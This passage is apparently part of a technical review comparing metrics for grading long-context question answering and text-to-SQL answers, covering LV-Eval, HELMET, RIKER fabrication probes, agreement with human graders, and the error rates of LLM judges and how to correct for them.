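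Two years later, *Dynamic Chunking and Selection for Reading Comprehension of Ultra-Long Context* (2025) still used six of LongBench's question answering datasets to test its method.

### Keywords in LV-Eval

*LV-Eval* (Yuan, Ning and colleagues, 2024) uses a three-step metric that tries to repair F1 rather than replace it. In its example of the problem, the reference answer is "Attention is all you need". The response "Attention matters" contains the key word but gets an F1 of only 0.29, while "CNN is all you need" gets 0.8 even though it names the wrong thing.

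1. People mark the keywords in each reference answer.
2. A program calculates the share of these keywords that appear in the response. If the share is too low, the response scores 0. The threshold is 0.4 for English and 0.2 for Chinese.
3. Otherwise, the score is F1, calculated after removing common words such as "of".

In the running example, C would score 0 if the only keyword were "24". If "million" were also a keyword, C would contain half the keywords, pass the check and keep its F1 of 0.5. The penalty for a fabricated figure therefore depends on how carefully people choose the keywords. D passes either way because its figure is right, and E still scores 0.

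Yuan and colleagues tested the metric on a model that could read about 32,000 tokens, only an eighth of each 256,000-word source. They had also replaced names and phrases in the texts and questions so that the model couldn't easily answer from memory. The model should therefore have scored at most about 12.5 out of 100.

| Metric | Score, 16,000-word sources | Score, 256,000-word sources |
|---|---|---|
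| Plain F1 | 66.49 | 26.43 |
| With the keyword check | 57.67 | 15.45 |
| With the keyword check and common words removed | 51.21 | 8.38 |

More than half of the plain F1 score on the longest sources seems to have come from wrong answers that shared words with the reference. The corrected metric removes this inflation, but it also lowers the score on the shortest sources, which the model could read in full. Some of that drop may come from good answers losing credit.

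*LV-Eval* also adds confusing facts to the sources. GPT-4 wrote statements that resembled the facts needed for an answer, and people edited them so that they didn't contradict those facts. One addition, for a question about Albert Einstein, was "Albert Beverley was an Italian astronomer". On one set of English questions, such additions lowered the score of ChatGLM3-6B-32k from 41.46 to 31.97, while five other models lost between 0.47 and 4.89 points. *EpMAN* (2025) uses the hardest version of these tests, with both confusing facts and replaced names.

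### Judges in HELMET

In *HELMET*, Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024) argue that overlap scores are too unreliable for long answers. Their main evidence comes from summaries of legal documents, generated from inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and scored with both ROUGE-L and an LLM judge, GPT-4o. The judge checked how many claims the generated and reference summaries shared and whether the text was fluent.

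| Model | ROUGE-L | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.8 | 53.5 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 24.7 | 38.8 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 22.0 | 15.1 |

ROUGE-L hardly distinguishes GPT-4o from a model with only a billion parameters, and it barely changes with the amount of text a model can read. When GPT-4o's input for summarizing novels increased from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, its score from the judge rose from 13.6 to 32.9, but its ROUGE-L rose only from 15.9 to 17.0. The judge was also GPT-4o, which could have favored its own summaries, but self-preference wouldn't explain the large gap between the two Llama models.

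For questions about books and film scripts, the judge receives the question, the reference and the response. It rates correctness from 0 to 3 and fluency as 0 or 1. The score is the product of the two ratings, rescaled to a range of 0 to 100. This helps with correct answers worded differently from the reference, such as B and E. But the judge doesn't receive the book or script, so it can't check added details like D's claim about Brazil.

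Yen and colleagues still use word matching for some tasks. They kept ROUGE for a set of questions about novels whose answers are mostly names. For retrieval-augmented generation, they check only that the response contains the reference, so D would pass.

### Database questions without a query

Long prompts also make it possible to skip the database query. *Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced LOFT, a benchmark in which some tasks put an entire database into the prompt as text. The model reads the text and answers directly. At 128,000 tokens, the models' accuracy on these tasks ranged from 0.13 to 0.38, compared with 0.65 for a system that wrote SQL queries and ran them.

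A model that answers without writing a query loses the protection against made-up numbers that the query provides. Accuracy counts an invented total and a sum that missed one row as the same error. *Holistic Reasoning with Long-Context LMs* extends this kind of test to ordinary prose with HoloBench, a benchmark where models perform database operations on facts scattered through a long text.

### Tests in 2026

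Long sources still had no standard metric by 2026. *LongBench Pro* (2026) has 1,500 samples of 8,000 to 256,000 tokens and uses a different metric for each type of task. The *M3Exam* benchmark of long conversations reports both F1 and a judge's score. Another approach is to build the source so that a program can check the answers without a judge.

#### How RIKER works

*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) describes a test called RIKER, which starts with the answers. Test makers usually start with documents and have people find the answers in them.

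1. A program fills a database with invented people, companies, dates and amounts, and records how they are related.
2. It turns these records into commercial leases, sales reports and staff evaluations using templates. The style, the order of sections and the optional clauses vary. No language model writes any of the text.
3. The program draws names from shared lists, so the same sales agent can appear in a lease, a sales report and an evaluation without contradictions.
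4. It generates questions from the database. Some concern a single document, such as the monthly rent in a lease. Others combine several documents, such as the total rent from all of one landlord's leases.
5. The model receives all the documents in its prompt and answers the questions.

The program can create new documents and questions at any time, so a model can't have memorized them in training. The scoring rule depends on the type of answer.

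| Type of answer | What counts as correct |
|---|---|
| Name, yes or no | An exact match with the database |
| Number | The same number, allowing for differences in formatting |
| List | The same items in any order |
| Structured answer with several accepted forms | Any of the known equivalent forms |

The questions also specify a format, such as a reply containing only a number. If the running example asked for revenue in dollars this way, "24,000,000" and "24000000" would both pass, and "42,000,000" would get no partial credit. But the format excludes additions like D's claim about Brazil, so RIKER can't measure how often models add unsupported remarks to correct answers.

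#### Questions with no answer

RIKER also includes *probe questions*, which have no answer in the documents. Some ask about a person or company that appears nowhere in them. The program takes the name from an unused part of its lists, so it looks as plausible as the names that do appear. The only correct response is "Unknown" or an equivalent. Others ask for a detail missing from a particular document, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause, and the correct response is "N/A" or an equivalent.

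Roig defines the fabrication rate from both kinds of probe:

**fabrication rate = probe questions answered incorrectly ÷ all probe questions.**

If a model gives a monthly rent for a tenant who doesn't exist, the claim has no support, even if the figure comes from another tenant's lease. Because the program has a record of which names it left out, it can identify the error without interpreting the documents. A model could get a fabrication rate of 0 by always abstaining, so the rate has to be read together with accuracy on answerable questions.

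#### Results for 35 models

In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) applied the method to 35 open-weight models, processing 172 billion tokens in total. Each model answered the questions eight times at each of four *temperatures*, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. The table shows each selected model's lowest fabrication rate across the four temperatures.

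| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.35% | 7.36% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 26.51% | 30.62% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.50% | 56.67% | Not tested |

GLM 4.5 had the lowest fabrication rate of all, at 1.19%. The median model fabricated answers to about a quarter of the probes at 32,000 tokens. Only 11 of the 35 models were tested at 200,000 tokens, and all 11 had rates above 10%. GLM 4.5 wasn't tested at that length because it can't process that much text.

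A test on short sources can mislead a developer. GLM 4.6 was among the best models at 32,000 tokens, but at 200,000 it gave a specific answer to more than two thirds of the probes, and its overall accuracy at its best settings fell from 93.3% to 37.7%. Qwen3 Next had the same fabrication rate at 32,000 tokens, but its rate rose only slightly at 200,000.

Changing the temperature had less effect than changing the model. Developers often set it to 0 for factual work, which removes the randomness. A temperature of 0 gave the best accuracy in 60% of the 90 combinations of model, length and hardware, but models fabricated less at a higher temperature in 53% of them. A temperature of 0 also made models more likely to get stuck repeating themselves on long sources. At 200,000 tokens, GLM 4.7 did this in 2.59% of its responses at temperature 0 and in 0.05% at temperature 1.

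#### How accuracy hides fabrication

In one comparison at 32,000 tokens, two Qwen3 models had almost the same overall accuracy but very different fabrication rates.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 89.80% | 14.93% |
| Qwen3 235B | 89.26% | 22.82% |

The study's scores imply that about a third of the questions were probes, so fabrication did lower overall accuracy. But Qwen3 235B made up for it by doing better on questions that had an answer. With each model at its best settings, it answered 96.2% of the single-document questions correctly, compared with 92.9% for the Coder model, and it was also ahead on questions that combined several documents. A test without probes would have ranked Qwen3 235B above the Coder model, even though it fabricates more.

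The contrast is greater between GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B. Their best scores on single-document questions were 91.5% and 90.2%, but their lowest fabrication rates were 3.4% and 49.5%. Finding a fact in a long source and recognizing that a fact is missing seem to be separate skills, and most reference-based tests measure only the first.

A fabrication rate also needs enough probes to be reliable. In Roig's first study, the shortest test had 110 questions, and the percentages imply that only 11 were probes. Qwen3 Next had a fabrication rate of 40.9% on that test, 19.9% in a follow-up with 150 probes in each of four sets, and 7.04% at its best temperature in the later study. Asking the same 11 questions eight times reduces the effect of random variation in the answers, but not of an unusual set of questions.

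#### Limits of the results

RIKER's documents are all in English and are tidier than most real ones, with no scanning errors, inconsistent formatting or contradictions between sources. Models could do worse on real company files, though RIKER's templates may also make some of its documents unusually hard to tell apart. The study didn't test closed models such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, and its open-weight models date from 2025 or earlier, so its rates don't describe the strongest systems of late 2026.

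Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI software to businesses and so has a commercial interest in how they choose and test models. At the time of publication, no one had replicated the findings with a different method. The fixed scoring rules make the results easier to check than a judge's ratings, and Roig promised to release the documents, questions and raw responses.

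## How well does each metric agree with human judges?

The six responses in the running example show what each metric can get wrong, but not how often those errors occur with real answers. Comparisons with human grades can measure that, but the results depend heavily on how researchers chose the sample and what they told graders to ignore.

### Short answers to factual questions

*Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, the source of K-Precision and its study of support, also contains a larger study of correctness. Flan-T5, Alpaca, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 each answered 300 questions from three datasets. The retrieved passages always included one that contained the answer. Graduate students saw the question, the reference answer and the response, but not the passages. Two of them graded each response and agreed 92% of the time, and a third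 settled the disagreements. They judged 961 of the 1,200 responses right and 239 wrong.

The table shows how closely each metric's scores followed these grades.

| Metric | Correlation with human grades |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 judge | 0.67 |
| GPT-3.5 judge | 0.61 |
| Token recall | 0.60 |
| BEM | 0.54 |
| Contains the reference | 0.53 |
| Token-level F1 | 0.47 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.46 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.32 |
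| Exact match | 0.27 |

BERTScore agreed with human judges less well than plain word matching did, as it had in Bulian and colleagues' experiment. BEM, which was trained on human judgments of equivalence, did better than token-level F1 but worse than token recall, which is much simpler.

The study's definition of correctness favored token recall, however. It covered only the part of a response that answers the question, and the study evaluated support for any additional information separately. Response D, "$24 million, driven by sales in Brazil", would therefore count as right. Token recall also ignores additions, so its lead over F1 would probably have been smaller if graders had marked down unsupported ones.

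A correlation doesn't distinguish false acceptance from false rejection, but the study's other figures allow a comparison of the two errors for three of the metrics. The GPT-4 judge gives only yes-or-no verdicts, so its average score for a group of responses is the share it accepted.

| Metric | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 78% | 0.4% |
| Token-level F1, pass mark of 0.5 | 61% | 3.8% |
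| GPT-4 judge | 11% | 13% |

The 61% for F1 comes from the paper's statement that F1 accepted 39% of right answers. Elsewhere the paper gives 39% as the share rejected, but that can't be correct, because 448 of the 961 right answers (47%) scored 0.3 or less and must have failed.

F1 erred here mainly by rejecting correct answers. It agreed with people on only about half of the responses, while a program that accepted everything would have agreed on 80%. But F1 accepted only 9 of the 239 wrong answers, compared with about 31 for the GPT-4 judge, so it would have been the better choice for someone concerned only with keeping wrong answers out.

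Most of this strictness probably comes from long responses rather than from error detection. On two of the three datasets, reference answers average just over two words, and most of the models wrote full sentences. If a wrong 20-token sentence shares one token with a two-token reference, its F1 is 2 ÷ 22 = 0.09. The same mistake in a two-token response such as "$42 million" scores 0.5 and passes. The 3.8% rate therefore doesn't apply to systems that give brief answers, or to tests where most answers are amounts of money.

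The researchers also classified the 448 correct answers with an F1 of 0.3 or less. In 61% of cases, the response was more elaborate than the reference. One question asked for the theater where the composer of the musical *Big Fish* is a resident artist, and the reference was "Ars Nova Theater". Alpaca gave the right theater in a sentence that also named the composer and the city. After SQuAD's clean-up, the sentence has 20 tokens, so its F1 is 2 × 3 ÷ (20 + 3) = 0.26, while its token recall is 1 because it contains all three reference tokens.

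Another 11% of the 448 were answers to open-ended questions such as "What was the Watergate scandal?". For that question, the reference described illegal activities by members of the Nixon administration, while Flan-T5 described a scandal that led to Nixon's resignation. Neither token recall nor semantic similarity handles such cases well, and they were also the GPT-4 judge's most common type of failure. The remaining cases included differences in precision, such as "August 25, 1939" for "1939", and questions that asked for a list when each reference contained only one item.

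### How the choice of metric reverses a ranking

The same researchers compared the four models with FiD, a much smaller model (220 million parameters) fine-tuned on each dataset. Here are the scores, from 0 to 100, on all 3,610 Natural Questions items.

| Model | Token-level F1 | Token recall |
|---|---|---|
| FiD | 53.9 | 54.5 |
| Flan-T5 | 50.6 | 54.0 |
| Alpaca | 19.5 | 48.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.2 | 58.0 |
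| Llama-2 | 9.8 | 59.3 |

FiD scores 54 on F1 against 16 for GPT-3.5, but on recall it scores 54 against 58. FiD's two scores are almost equal because fine-tuning trained it to answer in the brief style of the references. Llama-2 moves from last place on F1 to first on recall. On the other two datasets, GPT-3.5 also beats FiD on recall but not on F1.

Recall is probably closer to the truth than F1, given its higher correlation with human grades, but it favors long answers because each extra word is another chance to match the reference. Wrong answers averaged 0.23 on recall and 0.10 on F1. The graders didn't assess FiD's answers, so GPT-3.5's 4-point lead on recall could partly reflect length. The 38-point gap on F1 is much harder to reconcile with the human grades, which show that F1 rejects most right answers from models that write full sentences.

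### What happens when ROUGE decides which answers are hallucinations

Researchers also use overlap with a reference answer to label answers as hallucinated, and test hallucination detectors against those labels. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) examined a common version of this method, which labels an answer a hallucination if its ROUGE-L score is below 0.3. They had three people grade 200 answers to Natural Questions items from the open-weight model Mistral 7B. They also had an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, grade the same answers with access to the reference answers.

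Mistral answered from memory, without a source, so "hallucination" in this study means a wrong answer or a refusal to answer, not an answer unsupported by a source. The published ratios imply the following counts.

| Method | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L below 0.3 | 67 of 70 | 100 of 130 | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini judge | 67 of 70 | 24 of 130 | 0.74 | 0.96 |

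Both methods caught nearly all the wrong answers, but ROUGE-L also flagged more than three quarters of the right ones. Parts of the paper describe ROUGE as precise but prone to missing hallucinations, which is the opposite of what its results show.

Janiak and colleagues wanted to study ROUGE-L's mistakes, so they chose answers on which it disagreed with the judge. These counts therefore exaggerate how often it fails on ordinary answers.

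Most of the false rejections are due to answer length. With a two-token reference, a fully correct answer's F1 falls below 0.3 once the answer has 12 tokens, since 2 × 2 ÷ (12 + 2) = 0.29. In one example, the question was when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and the reference was "1813". The model's answer failed because it also named Jane Austen and repeated the title.

The opposite error occurs when a wrong answer is short. Asked how many episodes a season of *Grey's Anatomy* had, the model answered "23 episodes", but the reference was "24 episodes". The wrong answer scores 0.5 and passes, like "$42 million" in the running example.

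On the full set of questions, the gap between ROUGE-L and the judge depends heavily on the style of the answers. Without examples in the prompt, Mistral's accuracy on Natural Questions was 7.8% according to ROUGE-L and 39.0% according to the judge. With five examples of brief answers, it was 20.9% and 35.8%. The examples therefore nearly tripled the model's accuracy as measured by ROUGE-L, while the judge's verdicts suggest a slight decline. When answers are short, ROUGE-L is also no longer reliably stricter than the judge. With the same examples, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on SQuAD was 22.0% according to ROUGE-L and 18.3% according to the judge.

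BERTScore matched the judge's verdicts less closely than ROUGE did. Janiak and colleagues used the AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, to measure how well each metric separated the answers the judge had accepted from those it had rejected. Averaged over three datasets, without examples in the prompt, BERTScore reached 0.77 for Llama's answers and 0.73 for Mistral's, while ROUGE reached 0.88 and 0.83. BERTScore also scored lower than ROUGE when the prompt included examples. The judge was automated, but BERTScore also ranked below ROUGE against the human grades in the earlier study.

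#### Detectors that had learned to measure length

Faulty labels can make a poor detector look good. Janiak and colleagues tested several detectors that look for signs of uncertainty in the model, against both ROUGE-L's labels and the judge's. The table shows the AUC of two of them on Mistral's answers to Natural Questions, along with that of a detector that only counts the words or word pieces in the answer.

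| Detector | ROUGE-L's labels | Judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (how unlikely the model found its own words) | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy (how much the meaning varies over ten answers) | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |

With ROUGE-L's labels, answer length detects hallucinations better than either perplexity or semantic entropy. This is expected, since ROUGE-L labels most long answers as hallucinations whether or not they are right. Perplexity seems to have benefited from the same bias, and with the judge's labels it is not much better than chance. Semantic entropy gets less worse under the judge's labels and is the best of the three.

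The paper reports a 45.9% fall for perplexity, but it divides the difference by the new score. Relative to the old score, the fall is 31%. A few detectors scored higher with the judge's labels.

### Execution match and SQL experts

For execution match, the graders are usually SQL experts who decide whether a query correctly expresses the question. In *FLEX*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2024) chose 200 queries that two systems had written for BIRD, 100 whose results matched the reference result and 100 whose results differed, and had three experts grade them. The experts rejected 21 of the matching queries and accepted 17 of the others, so execution match agreed with them on 81% of the sample.

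Some of this agreement would occur by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for that:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).**

Execution match accepted exactly half the queries in this sample, so chance agreement was 50%. Kappa was therefore (0.81 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.62, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

*ROSE* (Pei, Hou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 585 queries for Spider and BIRD and found a kappa of only 0.26. *The Stochastic Shift* made a third comparison, using queries that call a language model from inside the database. The table gives the error rates in each study. The counts in the last three rows are calculated from published percentages.

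| Sample | Queries | Valid queries accepted | Flawed queries rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 200 | 79 of 96 (82%) | 83 of 104 (80%) |
| Pei and colleagues | 585 | 171 of 426 (40%) | 156 of 159 (98%) |
| *The Stochastic Shift*, BigQuery | 36 | 9 of 25 (36%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| *The Stochastic Shift*, ThalamusDB | 15 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |

The last two rows are a special case because the language model's judgments can differ for two valid queries, and the 33% is one query out of three.

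The difference between the two larger studies is harder to explain, since both used BIRD and similar systems. Sampling probably accounts for part of it. Only 174 of Pei and colleagues' 585 queries (30%) matched the reference result, but the systems that supplied their BIRD queries score 51% to 72% on execution match elsewhere in the same paper, so the sample seems to contain unusually many mismatches.

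In their sample, 98% of the matching queries and 62% of the others were valid. As a rough correction, if two thirds of the queries had matched and these proportions had held, execution match would have accepted about 76% of valid queries, close to Kim and colleagues' 82%. The 40% figure therefore reflects the sample more than how execution match treats a typical set of queries.

Kim and colleagues' experts rejected 21% of the matching queries, while Pei and colleagues' experts rejected only 2%. Sampling doesn't explain this difference, but different grading standards are a likely reason. Many flaws in matching queries would affect the results only on other data, and graders can reasonably disagree about whether to penalize them. Pei and colleagues kept only queries on which two experts agreed, which probably removed many such cases. They acknowledge that this filter favors clear-cut queries.

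None of these studies applied all three metrics to the same answers. Their results can't be used to rank the metrics either, because a correlation of 0.47 with students' grades of sentences isn't comparable to a kappa of 0.62 with experts' grades of queries. Experts who approve a query also haven't checked the sentence that a system writes from its result. A direct comparison would need systems that produce both a query and a written answer, and people to check the written answer against the database.

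### LLM judges as a yardstick

In most of these studies, LLM judges agree with people better than the older metrics do, and researchers increasingly use them in place of human graders. The LLM judges' error rates vary with the model, the prompt and the material they are given.

FLEX also introduces its own judge, which gives a language model the question, the database schema, both queries and a list of criteria. With GPT-4o, this judge agreed with human judges at a kappa of 0.87 on 200 queries, compared with 0.62 for execution match. Two earlier types of judge did no better than execution match on the same queries. The FLEX judge graded all 1,534 questions in BIRD's development set in under 20 minutes for about $6, whereas people needed about two hours to grade 200.

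ROSE uses two judges. When a query's result differs from the reference result, the first judge decides whether the query answers the question, without seeing the reference query. If it approves the query, the second judge uses the reference query to look for a reason to overturn the verdict. When the results match, ROSE uses only the second judge, to catch queries that return the right result by coincidence.

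Studies from 2026 also measured how well humans agree with judges that compare results instead of queries. In *AGENTNLQ*, Bogdanov, Jung and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o compare the results of 235 queries with the reference results, and human graders agreed with 98% of its verdicts. For *Benchmarking Text-to-Python against Text-to-SQL* (2026), three experts reviewed 600 verdicts from a similar judge and found them consistent with their own.

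The table shows both kinds of error where the published figures allow it.

| Judge | Material | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1,200 text answers | 11% | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Janiak and colleagues' 200 text answers | 18% | 4% |
| FLEX, using OpenAI's o3 | Pei and colleagues' 585 queries | 28% | 3% |
| ROSE, using OpenAI's o3 | The same 585 queries | 9% | 6% |
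| GPT-4o | Bogdanov and colleagues' 235 query results | 0% | 5% |

The last row is probably too favorable. The graders belonged to the team that built the system, and they reviewed the judge's verdicts instead of grading the results independently, so they may have been inclined to agree. The judge's task was also easier, because a result counted as correct if it contained the reference value, even alongside other values.

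#### What the judge is shown

Judges are much less reliable without a reference. When Kim and colleagues removed the reference query and its result from the prompt, FLEX's kappa fell from 0.87 to 0.29. Pei and colleagues' first judge, which is not given the reference query, accepted 59 of 159 flawed queries when used alone. Adding the second judge reduced this to 9 but led to 13 more valid queries being rejected. So a reference is useful even when it is sometimes wrong, provided the judge can overrule it.

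Showing a judge the results of the queries can also mislead it. Kim and colleagues leave the results out when they match, because a judge that sees identical results tends to overlook logical errors. On these queries, FLEX agreed with experts 88% of the time without the results and 82% with them. *The Stochastic Shift* reports the same weakness. Its comparison judge accepted a query that wrongly removed duplicates, because both versions of the query happened to return the same rows.

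Another judge had to imagine a small database on which the two queries would give different results. It rejected every flawed query on both systems, but also about a third of the valid ones. The paper's own method has the judge assess a query's ordinary database logic separately from its instructions to the language model. On BigQuery, it accepted all 25 valid queries and rejected 10 of the 11 flawed ones.

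#### Which model does the judging

On Pei and colleagues' queries, FLEX's kappa fell from 0.87 to 0.57 with o3, 0.44 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.29 with DeepSeek-R1. The different sample may explain some of the drop. Kim and colleagues also chose their prompt by comparing several versions on the same 200 queries that produced the 0.87, which tends to inflate the result. ROSE's advantage could also shrink when other teams test it, because Pei and colleagues built both the judge and the test set.

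A judge with known error rates is still useful, because its average score can be corrected. Suppose a judge rejects a share r of right answers and accepts a share w of wrong ones. If the true accuracy is t, the judge will report

reported accuracy = t × (1 − r) + (1 − t) × w.

Solving for t gives

**t = (reported accuracy − w) ÷ (1 − r − w).**

The GPT-4 judge in the first row has r = 0.11 and w = 0.13. If it reports an accuracy of 74%, the corrected figure is (0.74 − 0.13) ÷ 0.76 = 80%, the share of answers that people accepted in that study. If it reports 51%, the corrected figure is 50%. This judge slightly overstates the accuracy of systems whose true accuracy is below about 54% and understates the accuracy of better ones, so the gap between a weak system and a strong one looks smaller than it is.

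The correction works only if the error rates come from answers like those under test, so a team would need to grade a sample of its own system's answers by hand. Two systems with different styles may need separate corrections. These error rates also apply only to comparisons with a reference. A judge checking whether a source supports a response can accept far more bad answers, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did in Cheng and colleagues' test.

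#### Stronger models and a growing gap

Pei and colleagues used ROSE to rescore 19 systems on 500 BIRD questions. The table shows four of them. CSC-SQL is a 32-billion-parameter system fine-tuned for writing SQL, while the GPT models received only a prompt.

| System | Execution accuracy | ROSE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.2% | 50.6% | 9.4 |
| GPT-4 | 49.0% | 66.5% | 17.5 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 88.9% | 33.2 |
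| CSC-SQL | 71.5% | 78.3% | 6.8 |

GPT-5 scores 16 points below CSC-SQL on execution accuracy but 11 points above it on ROSE. This reversal resembles the one between FiD and GPT-3.5 and probably has a similar cause. Pei and colleagues argue that fine-tuned systems learn the conventions of a benchmark's reference queries, such as which columns to return, while a general model often writes a valid query in another form. Kim and colleagues also found that execution match wrongly rejected fewer queries from fine-tuned open models than from other models.

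The size of GPT-5's gain is less certain. Experts graded 585 queries, none of them from GPT-5, so nobody has measured how often ROSE is wrong about GPT-5's queries. The judging model, o3, also comes from the same company as GPT-5 and may be more likely to accept queries in GPT-5's style. Even so, CSC-SQL would be the better system only if ROSE were wrong about more than a tenth of GPT-5's queries, nearly always in GPT-5's favor.
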